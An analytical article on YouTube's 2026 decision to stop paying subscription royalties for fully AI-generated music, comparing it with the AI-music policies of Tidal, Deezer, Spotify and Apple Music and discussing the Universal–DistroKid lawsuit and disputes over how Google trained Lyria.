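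Streaming royalties have never depended on effort. A singer who records a song in one take earns as much per play as a band that spent a year on its album. Suno's preference for judging human effort sounds fairer, but it would hold AI users to a standard that YouTube applies to nobody else.

The better argument for AI musicians is about authorship. Someone who writes lyrics, rejects nineteen versions and keeps the twentieth has made creative choices, however long they took. YouTube could recognise some of those choices, and its examples don't make clear whether lyrics and arrangement count. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, expects the rule to raise more questions about what YouTube counts as automatically generated.

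But nobody can hear the nineteen rejected versions in the finished file. YouTube therefore has a practical case for judging the recording, even if doing so excludes some people who care about their songs. That case would be more convincing if Diab stopped describing the target as low-effort music.

### What the Ditto survey can explain

In Ditto Music's survey, 47% of more than 5,000 independent artists used AI somewhere in their work, which gave YouTube a reason to avoid a stricter rule. A random sample of 5,000 would normally put the true figure within about 1.4 percentage points of 47%, but neither Houghton nor Boles, who both took the figure from PCMag, describes how Ditto chose its respondents. If Ditto asked its own customers, the result may not hold for artists who use other distributors, and it would not cover those signed to major labels. Artists with strong feelings about AI may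 also have been more willing to answer.

What counted as use is equally uncertain. Houghton describes AI in artists' "creative workflow", while Boles places it somewhere in their "process", which could include cover art or a press release. Houghton also links the figure to an article on musicians' low earnings and the cost of touring, so AI may have been only one topic in the questionnaire.

The case for a narrow rule still holds despite these doubts. Even if Ditto's figure were twice the true one, nearly a quarter of independent artists would be using AI, and a ban on paying any of them would have caused an uproar. But the survey can't show that musicians approve of where YouTube drew the line. A guitarist who uses automated mastering may think a song with a generated voice should earn nothing, even if a human played the guitar on it.

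YouTube had other reasons to limit the exclusion to fully AI-generated music. The major labels' own artists and producers can use AI music tools, so a stricter rule could have cost the labels money too. It would also have put YouTube in conflict with customers of Google's own music generator.

### Whether advertising income makes it a half-measure

Most press commentators approved of the rule but considered it a lesser step than a ban. Stereogum called it "a step in the right direction" just after noting how pleased the public was when Tidal banned AI music. Hughes credited YouTube with "at least nominal strides" and found the move less drastic than those of some rivals. But he thought cutting off revenue was a good start, because he doubted that people upload hundreds of similar Suno tracks just because they love doing it.

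Hughes relied on an early Variety report when he wrote that YouTube would demonetise every AI song, which overstates the rule. He also noticed that YouTube's advertising policy requires "original" and "authentic" content, and suggested that YouTube could also use that policy against generated music. If YouTube enforces it strictly, many mass uploaders will lose advertising income as well as subscription royalties, and the result will be closer to a full payment ban.

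There is also a case for treating advertising and subscription income differently, because extra listening can increase advertising income but does not enlarge the subscription pool. On this view, removing the track from the pool addresses the harm to other artists, and taking away its advertising income would only punish the uploader.

That argument holds only if generated music adds to total listening. When someone without a subscription plays an hour of generated piano music instead of an hour by a human pianist, the pianist loses the advertising income from that hour, but YouTube can sell advertisements beside either. YouTube therefore has a financial reason to keep fully AI-generated tracks online and open to advertising, in addition to Diab's stated wish to let new kinds of music grow.

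Boles argues that the exclusion requires YouTube to give up less than any other measure available to it. Listeners lose no songs, and he argues that generated tracks were never what attracted its 150 million subscribers. Hutchinson explains that YouTube needs good relations with the music industry to remain a leading place to promote new releases. *The right side of history*, YouTube's 2026 post on its music strategy, presents the campaign for the rapper Baby Keem's album *Ca$ino* as a model. The campaign began with documentary footage, continued with a listening event for fans and ended with a music video. YouTube needs artists and labels to keep bringing it such campaigns, and it can please them with this rule while giving up little.

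A measure that costs YouTube little can still work, and Hughes may be right that money attracts most mass uploaders. But the change will barely affect those who earn mainly from advertising. *YouTube is cutting off AI music from subscription revenue* (Campbell, 2026) describes YouTube as taking "a step down that path" towards a ban, but Diab told Flynn that YouTube's philosophy is not to remove content entirely.

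### Whether outsiders can trust the classification

Boles also considers the exclusion the hardest measure to audit. He proposes watching how many tracks YouTube reclassifies in the first quarter, and thinks outsiders will find the policy hard to judge if YouTube does not publish that number.

Even that number would leave open the main question of how many human recordings were misclassified. If YouTube announced that it had reclassified 200,000 tracks as fully AI, outsiders could not tell whether 200 or 20,000 of them were human recordings. They would also need to know how many artists had successfully appealed, but YouTube has not yet announced an appeals process. That count would still understate the errors, because some artists would never notice the missing money.

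Events at DistroKid in October 2026 show how quickly trust can break down. Universal had sued the distributor over AI uploads in September, and DistroKid began removing certain tracks from streaming services. Smith (2026), in *DistroKid Extends Reply Deadline, Pulls Tracks Amid UMG Suit*, asked how many of them were not AI. Independent artists complained that they had done nothing wrong, according to Houghton (2026), in *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit*. Some of these artists may be mistaken or untruthful, but a company under legal pressure risks more by leaving a generated track online than by removing a human one. The labels' lobbying puts YouTube under similar but milder pressure.

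The best defence of secrecy is that uploaders would exploit anything YouTube revealed. If it published a detector score for every track, someone could keep making small changes to a generated song and uploading it again until the score fell below the threshold. YouTube therefore has good reason to keep its methods and individual scores private.

That does not justify withholding totals or refusing an outside test. An independent auditor could submit 10,000 human recordings, mixed with recordings known to be fully or partly generated, and count how many YouTube classified wrongly. If YouTube misjudged one human recording in a thousand, the auditor would expect to find about ten such errors. YouTube would not have to reveal how the detector works. Deezer already publishes a false-positive rate for its own detector, and YouTube could at least do the same, since artists currently have to take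 its classifications on trust.

### Google's own music generator

Google owns YouTube and makes the music generator Lyria, so it profits from people who generate music while its subsidiary decides which generated music earns royalties. Boles sees a tension in Diab's promise to protect musicians without blocking tools such as Lyria, because Lyria belongs to the same company as YouTube.

The rule doesn't openly favour Google's Lyria. A song made entirely by Lyria should lose its subscription royalties, just as one made entirely by Suno does. Google may even find Lyria songs easier to detect, since it can read its own SynthID watermark.

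YouTube has a conflict of interest in deciding how much help from a generator still counts as assistance. A more lenient definition makes Google's Lyria more useful to people who want to earn from their music, but it also benefits Suno's customers, so leniency is not evidence of favouritism. YouTube could address much of the suspicion by reporting how many exclusions involve each generator.

A more serious dispute concerns how Google trained Lyria. A group of independent musicians has sued Google, alleging that it trained Lyria 3 on songs they had uploaded to YouTube without their permission for that use. The headline of Antipov (2026), *Загрузил песню на YouTube — обучил ИИ-конкурента* ("Uploaded a song to YouTube, trained an AI competitor"), sums up their grievance.

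Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the musicians could not prove it had used their songs and that YouTube's terms would have allowed the use anyway. Under those terms, uploaders let the company reproduce, distribute and make derivative works from their videos, according to Ferra.ru's *Google использовала песни с YouTube для обучения ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Verge. Google declined to tell The Verge whether it trains Lyria on YouTube videos.

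Google can make the second argument, that its licence covers training, without admitting that any took place. 钟 (2026), in *被诉擅用 YouTube 歌曲训练 Lyria 音乐 AI，谷歌拒不承认*, notes that defendants often dispute the evidence in court filings and then claim a right to do the thing alleged. Google's refusal to answer a plain question from journalists raises more suspicion than this argument does.

The payout rule addresses little of the complaint in the musicians' lawsuit. Diab wrote that artists want control over their voice and likeness and fair pay for their work, but none of the three updates in his post concerns training. If Google did train on the musicians' songs, it may owe them for that whether or not generated tracks later compete with them for royalties. An artist who earns $100 a month from YouTube subscriptions might gain between $1 and $3 from the exclusion, which is too little to serve as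 a licence fee.

Other companies besides Google face such claims. *Class Action Lawyers Fight for Indie Artists Exploited by Generative AI Training* (Boisvert, July 2026) describes a series of class actions against AI companies on behalf of independent artists. Major labels can negotiate licences, as Warner has with Suno, but a musician without a label may have no way to be heard except by joining one of these suits.

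### Universal's lawsuit against DistroKid

Universal is also putting pressure on the companies that deliver generated music to streaming services. On 15 September 2026 it sued DistroKid in a Delaware federal court, calling the distributor an "AI-slop pipeline", according to Law360's *UMG Says DistroKid Is Copyright-Infringing 'AI-Slop Pipeline'*. DistroKid says it delivers about 40% of new music released worldwide, so a change in its checks on uploads would affect every large streaming service.

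In its 52-page complaint, Universal says DistroKid kept distributing unauthorised sped-up and slowed-down versions of its recordings, even after acknowledging that it lacked the rights to a track. Universal's other main accusation is that DistroKid engages in deceptive practices by presenting itself as an ally against AI slop while flooding the services with it. Houghton (2026), in *UMG Sues DistroKid For Alleged AI 'Slop' and Copyright Theft*, describes the AI music at issue as undisclosed, and Universal says the suit "is not about" music clearly labelled as AI.

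Universal lists 1,000 recordings in its copyright claim and expects to add thousands more. Statutory damages range from $750 per work to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so those 1,000 recordings could cost DistroKid between $750,000 and $150 million. But a sped-up copy of a Universal song can infringe copyright without any AI, and a new song from Suno may not copy any particular recording. A win on copyright alone would therefore not establish that distributors have to screen for generated music.

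On 4 December, the day YouTube announced its rule, DistroKid asked the court to dismiss Universal's lawsuit. It said Universal had sued "to hobble DistroKid's superior value proposition" and called the claim that it lacks adequate filtering "flat-out wrong". DistroKid handles tens of millions of recordings, and it says Universal cites only five cases in which DistroKid kept distributing tracks that no streaming service had flagged. It also said it charges a flat fee and earns nothing extra when a customer uploads more.

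DistroKid's point about its flat fee is fair for existing customers, but someone who opens an account to upload generated tracks still pays the fee, and a distributor known for lax checks might attract more such people. DistroKid's other argument, that Universal would gain more from inflated streams than a distributor would because it has 35% of the market, is weak. In a fixed pool, fake plays of other people's tracks shrink Universal's share, so it would gain only from fake plays of its own recordings. Boles points out that in making this argument, DistroKid also concedes that people are gaming the pool.

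Some outside figures support Universal's choice of target. The Streaming Integrity Initiative examined 1,551 AI-made tracks submitted to its charts in early 2026 and found that DistroKid had distributed 75.8% of them, nearly twice the share of all new music it claims to distribute. Suno had generated 90.4% of the 1,551 tracks. However, tracks submitted to a chart are not a random sample, and a cheap distributor popular with amateurs would probably carry many AI tracks even if its checks were as good as other distributors'.

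In October, *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* (Houghton, 2026) reported that Universal and Sony had asked a court to make DistroKid disclose how much AI music it sends to streaming services, as evidence for their case against Suno. That figure would also help anyone judging YouTube's rule, because YouTube relies partly on what distributors declare.

Suing a streaming service looks less promising. A California federal judge permanently dismissed a proposed class action in which the rapper RBX accused Spotify of failing to stop bots from distorting royalties. The judge found that Spotify had no duty to protect artists from other people's misconduct, according to Law360's *Spotify Beats Rapper's Bot-Streaming Royalty Suit For Good*. Labels can still put commercial pressure on the services, as they did with YouTube, and sue distributors.

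Strauss, whose praise YouTube printed beside its payout rule, runs Create Music Group, which bought a stake in DistroKid at the end of October. Universal is suing DistroKid over AI uploads. Labels and distributors can evidently agree that YouTube is handling AI carefully and still disagree about who should keep generated music out.

Universal's reply to the motion is due on 15 January 2027, and DistroKid's next brief is due on 5 February. An earlier case offers little guidance because Universal and two other music companies settled their $500 million suit against the distributor Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore in April 2026 on undisclosed terms. If the Delaware case goes ahead, Universal's lawyers could obtain DistroKid's takedown records and details of its detection tools. Other distributors would then have reason to screen uploads more strictly. They might then reject independent musicians'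 songs before YouTube has classified them.

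## Comparing YouTube's rule with those of other streaming services

Streaming services no longer treat fully AI-generated tracks the same way. Tidal said it would start deleting them on 9 December 2026. Deezer and Spotify keep them and pay for genuine plays, but restrict which ones they recommend. Apple Music asks labels and distributors to declare AI use and pays as before. Once Tidal's ban takes effect, YouTube is the only one of the five that keeps fully AI-generated tracks available but pays no subscription royalties for them.

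| Service | Who classifies | What triggers the rule | Availability | Recommendations | Subscription royalties | Advertising income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Distributors declare, YouTube checks | A fully generated recording | Stays | Fewer for low-quality tracks | No | Possible |
| Tidal, from 9 December | Distributors declare, Tidal checks with a detector | A fully generated recording | Deleted or rejected | No | No | No |
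| Deezer | Deezer's own detector | A fully generated recording | Stays, with a label and a filter | No | Yes, for genuine plays | Yes, for genuine plays |
| Spotify | Artists declare, Spotify reviews | An AI-generated artist identity, spam, or too few plays | Stays, unless it is spam or impersonation | No for AI personas and spam | Yes, from 1,000 streams a year | Yes, from 1,000 streams a year |
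| Apple Music | Labels and distributors | A declaration of AI use | Stays | No announced limit | Yes | No free tier with advertising |

### Tidal's move from no royalties to a ban

Tidal first tried a rule much like YouTube's. It announced on 29 June that from 15 July it would keep fully AI-generated tracks online with an "AI" badge but stop paying royalties on them, according to The Fader's *Tidal cracked down on AI music. Here’s how other streaming platforms compare* (2026). Tidal's *AI Policy* also let listeners use the settings to stop AI-labelled recordings from playing.

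On 24 November, Tidal announced that it would delete wholly AI-generated tracks, reject new ones and forbid distributors to deliver them. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) reports that Tidal had identified 43% of the tracks delivered over the previous 90 days as wholly AI-generated, and more than 60% on 6 November. Robert Andersen, Tidal's music lead, wrote that tagging and demonetising such tracks had not been enough.

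These figures are the closest thing to a trial of YouTube's approach, and they are not encouraging. Tidal had stopped paying before the 90 days began, yet it still expects to turn away 80,000 to 85,000 tracks a day. Ending royalties may have slowed the growth, but Tidal gave no comparable figure for the months before July. Tidal is also far smaller than Spotify (Boles, 2026, *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*), and an uploader who lost its royalties could still earn from the same file elsewhere. YouTube pays out much more, so its exclusion should discourage more people, but Tidal's experience makes it doubtful that one service can stop mass uploading by refusing to pay.

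Tidal's ban will move almost no further money to human artists, because Tidal had already cut the tracks off from royalties. Few of the tracks were being played anyway. About 27 million tracks, or 6.3% of the catalogue, carry Tidal's AI tag, and 96% of those had no plays in the past three months, according to Houghton (2026), in *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks*. Houghton describes the music as noise that 96% of listeners ignore, but the figure is a share of tagged tracks, not of listeners. Roughly a million tagged tracks were played in that period.

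Andersen expects to delete 29 million tracks, 2 million more than Tidal has tagged. Boles points out that none of the reports explains the difference. New deliveries could account for much of it, since 80,000 a day would add 1.2 million tracks in the fifteen days between the announcement and the ban.

Deletion does solve a problem that YouTube's rule does not address. According to GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026), an unplayed track can still appear in a search or on the wrong artist's page. Withholding royalties does little to help a fan who finds it there. Tidal had already removed more than 65,000 tracks that it suspected of copying real artists' names.

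### What Tidal counts as fully AI

Tidal's definition distinguishes recordings from compositions more clearly than YouTube's does. It covers recordings that are "wholly generated", and Tidal takes no action over AI-generated compositions. The rule therefore wouldn't apply to a band's recording of an AI-generated song, but it would apply to the whole track if a songwriter had Suno sing and play a country ballad, even if a human wrote the lyrics. YouTube could settle its own doubtful cases by adding a similar sentence.

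According to Tidal's policy page, some tracks that are "99% AI-generated (or less)" will remain unlabelled, so the generated song with one human tambourine part would stay on Tidal too. This may change. Before the ban, Tidal planned to extend its measures to "substantially" AI-generated recordings as detection improved, and Houghton describes the present limit as applying only for now. Bandcamp, where artists sell music directly to fans, has banned music made wholly or substantially by AI since January. Services that now accept songs with human vocals over a mostly generated backing may not all continue to do so.

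Tidal's ban on royalties for AI-generated music makes no exception for tracks from generators whose developers have paid for their training data. In June, Tidal acknowledged a debate over whether tracks from "fairly and properly licensed" models should earn royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. YouTube has not announced such an exception either, so Suno's licence from Warner probably makes no difference to a Suno track's subscription royalties on YouTube.

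To find undeclared tracks, Tidal uses a detector from Ircam Amplify, the commercial arm of the French music research institute IRCAM. The company claims 99% accuracy and a false-positive rate below 0.02%, though Boles notes that nobody has audited the second figure. If the 27 million tagged tracks are 6.3% of the catalogue, about 400 million others are untagged, and even a 0.02% error rate across those would mean 80,000 wrongly flagged recordings. Exempting older music would prevent most of those errors, but not those among new releases. Tidal's figures imply that about 110,000 tracks delivered each day are not wholly AI-generated, so the same rate would wrongly reject about 22 a day, or 8,000 a year.

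Boles wanted Tidal to publish an appeals route before the ban began, since none of the reports he read described one. Tidal's support guide does contain one, and GeekRadar found it still there in late November. However, the guide offers it to artists who "did not use AI to create the recording". A singer who performed over AI-generated strings could not truthfully say that, even though the track is within the rules. Tidal should widen the wording, because this singer is more likely than most to be wrongly flagged and need an appeal.

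### Deezer labels and pays

Deezer labels the fully AI tracks that its detector finds and keeps them out of recommendations. Boles reports that listeners can hide these tracks with a setting and will also be able to remove them from search results by the end of 2026. Houghton (2026) reports in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* that Deezer has offered the detection software to other services.

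Deezer still pays royalties on a fully AI track when real people play it. Plays by listeners who knowingly choose a generated song therefore count, and a musician whose work is wrongly flagged as AI keeps being paid. This policy is workable while such tracks get only a few per cent of streams, most of them fraudulent. If a generated song became a hit with real listeners, Deezer would have no rule to stop it from lowering everyone else's royalties.

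### Spotify judges the artist and counts the plays

Spotify has no rule against fully AI music as such. Since mid-September it has put an "AI Persona" badge on profiles whose public identity, including the name and pictures, appears to be AI-generated. By default it leaves these artists out of editorial and algorithmic recommendations, though people who follow them may still get their music. Artists can declare an AI persona themselves, and those labeled by Spotify's reviewers can appeal.

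Spotify stresses that the badge is about the artist's identity, not how the music was made. A singer who performs every note but appears as a photorealistic generated face could get one, while someone who releases Suno songs under their own name and photograph should not. Spotify also offers AI Credits, which let artists disclose that they used AI for the lyrics, vocals or instruments. The credits are voluntary, so artists who want to hide their use of AI are unlikely to add them.

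In October, Spotify said it had removed more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from recommendations in 2026. Houghton writes that Spotify considers skip rates and listener reports, and that it still pays standard royalties on legitimate streams. Coverage of the update also mentions 75 million deleted tracks. Giella calls these AI tracks, but *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026) calls them spam. "Spam" is more accurate, because Spotify had already given the same number in 2025 for a year's worth of spam, and spam is not always AI-generated.

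Spotify is preparing a paid AI tool that will let subscribers make covers and remixes of songs by participating artists, who will share the revenue. It has licences for the tool from Universal and the publisher Kobalt. This arrangement depends on whether the original artist agreed, rather than on how much of the result a person performed.

Flynn reports that Spotify also presents its royalty threshold as a defence against paying for AI tracks. A recording earns nothing unless it has had at least 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months. Spotify introduced the threshold in 2024 for all music, and the money that tracks below it would have earned goes to those that meet it.

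### Apple Music relies on declarations

Apple Music introduced its AI tags, called Transparency Tags, in March 2026. They cover the artwork, the recording and the composition. Giella notes that the tags rely on what a label or distributor declares, not on a detector. Interspace Music's *What the World Cup Gave Music* reports no change to what the tracks earn.

A tag doesn't reduce the uploader's royalties, so uploaders have little financial reason to lie about it. That is an advantage over YouTube's system, where an honest declaration can end the subscription income. But tags also don't reduce the reward for uploading generated music, and a careless or dishonest uploader can omit them.

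Apple is moving towards a stricter policy. Boles, relying on Billboard's report of an email, writes that Apple plans a visible "Made With AI" label and has built internal detection tools. Omitting a tag will become riskier if Apple starts checking declarations against a detector, but also more tempting if listeners avoid labelled songs.

### Two songs on five services

Suppose someone releases two songs generated entirely by Suno and discloses this. On every service, one gets 5,000 plays a month and the other gets 50. All the plays are genuine, and neither song imitates a real singer or breaks any other rule. On YouTube, Deezer and Spotify, 60% of the plays come from subscribers and the rest carry advertising. On Tidal and Apple Music, all the plays come from subscribers. For simplicity, every service pays the same invented rates of $4 per 1,000 subscriber plays and $1 per 1,000 plays with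 advertising.

| Service | Song with 5,000 plays, before any rule | After the rules | Song with 50 plays, before any rule | After the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | $14 | $2 | $0.14 | $0.02 |
| Tidal, from 9 December | $20 | $0 | $0.20 | $0 |
| Deezer | $14 | $14 | $0.14 | $0.14 |
| Spotify | $14 | $14 | $0.14 | $0 |
| Apple Music | $20 | $20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |

The popular song easily passes Spotify's threshold, with 60,000 streams a year. The other song gets only 600 a year, so it never earns anything there. It would need about 84 streams a month to qualify.

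The table assumes that the songs keep their plays, which overstates their likely earnings on Deezer. If recommendations had supplied 40% of the popular song's audience, losing them would reduce it to 3,000 plays and $8.40 a month. The song could also lose recommendations on Spotify if the uploader's profile got the AI Persona badge. The song with 50 plays might well not lead to a badge, because Spotify began its reviews with artists above certain audience thresholds. On YouTube, the loss of recommendations would depend on whether YouTube considered the song low-quality.

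A song with 50 plays a month earns very little, but a bulk uploader has many such songs. A thousand of them get 50,000 plays a month, the same as ten songs with 5,000 each. On YouTube, earnings from either catalogue fall from $140 to $20. On Spotify, the ten popular songs still earn $140, while the thousand obscure ones earn nothing. Spotify's threshold therefore works well against bulk uploads but has no effect on an AI hit, whereas YouTube's rule reduces earnings from both by the same proportion.

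A bulk uploader can get around Spotify's 1,000-play threshold by concentrating plays on fewer songs. Automated accounts that spread 50,000 plays over a thousand songs could instead play fifty of them 1,000 times each, and all fifty would qualify within a month unless Spotify detected the fraud. To get around YouTube's rule, the uploader would have to add a human part to every song or hide that the songs are fully AI-generated.

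The threshold needs no detector, so it can't mistake a human recording for a generated one. But it takes money from small human artists by design. A singer with forty home-recorded songs, each with 50 plays a month, has 24,000 streams a year on Spotify. Those streams would be worth about $67 at the rates in the example, but the singer earns nothing because each song falls below the threshold. YouTube would pay the singer in full if it classified the songs correctly. Some of this singer's $67 can go to a generated song that passed the threshold, which makes it odd to offer the threshold as protection from AI music.

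### What a wrong classification costs

If the song with 5,000 plays were a human recording that both services mistook for AI-generated music, YouTube would cut the musician's income from $14 to $2 a month, but people could still listen. On Tidal, the income would fall from $20 to nothing, and fans who followed a link to the new single would not find it. Tidal could restore the recording after an appeal, but could not recover the attention it missed in its release week.

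On Deezer, the musician would keep earning from every play but would lose recommendations, and the music would be publicly labeled as AI-generated. For some musicians, that would be worse than losing $12 a month. A mistaken AI Persona badge on Spotify could do even more harm, because it signals that the artist may not exist and affects everything on the profile, though Spotify notifies the artist. Such errors are less likely under Apple Music's present system, because a false tag normally comes from the record label or distributor, which can correct it.

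Tidal's ban also gives uploaders a stronger reason to lie on the form than YouTube's rule does. Someone who wants to stay on Tidal might falsely claim to have sung a backing vocal, and the distributor could then pass the same answer to YouTube. The ban may make the declarations YouTube relies on less trustworthy. But it could also help YouTube if distributors respond by checking the audio of everything they deliver, as Houghton expects.

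### Why YouTube did not ban the tracks

Diab attributed YouTube's reluctance to ban generated music to its history of user uploads, and a comparison with Tidal helps explain why. Tidal gets most of its music from distributors and can forbid them to deliver generated recordings. If YouTube rejected a generated song from a distributor, anyone could still upload it with a still picture, use it in a dance video, or play half of it in a review. To enforce a ban, YouTube would have to decide which of those videos counted as the song and which only contained it.

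YouTube has also long dealt with unwelcome music by changing who gets paid instead of removing the music. As with Content ID, the payout exclusion means an upload can stay online while the money goes to somebody else. YouTube also has some reason to leave room for what Diab, speaking to Flynn, called "potentially new things", since it became popular through videos no broadcaster would have commissioned.

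This history does not fully explain the decision. Tidal's ban also covers Tidal Upload, where artists post music directly, and artists and labels upload Bandcamp's whole catalogue themselves. YouTube could have removed fully AI releases from YouTube Music and left ordinary videos alone. Some generated music would still have got through, but the removal would have kept generated albums out of the app that subscribers pay for.

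The size of the audience for AI tracks may matter more. Boles argues that deletion was easy for Tidal because hardly anyone played the tracks, and that a service where AI songs had a real audience would find the choice much harder. YouTube has more than 2 billion monthly viewers of music videos, and some generated songs have surely found listeners among them, though YouTube has not said how many.
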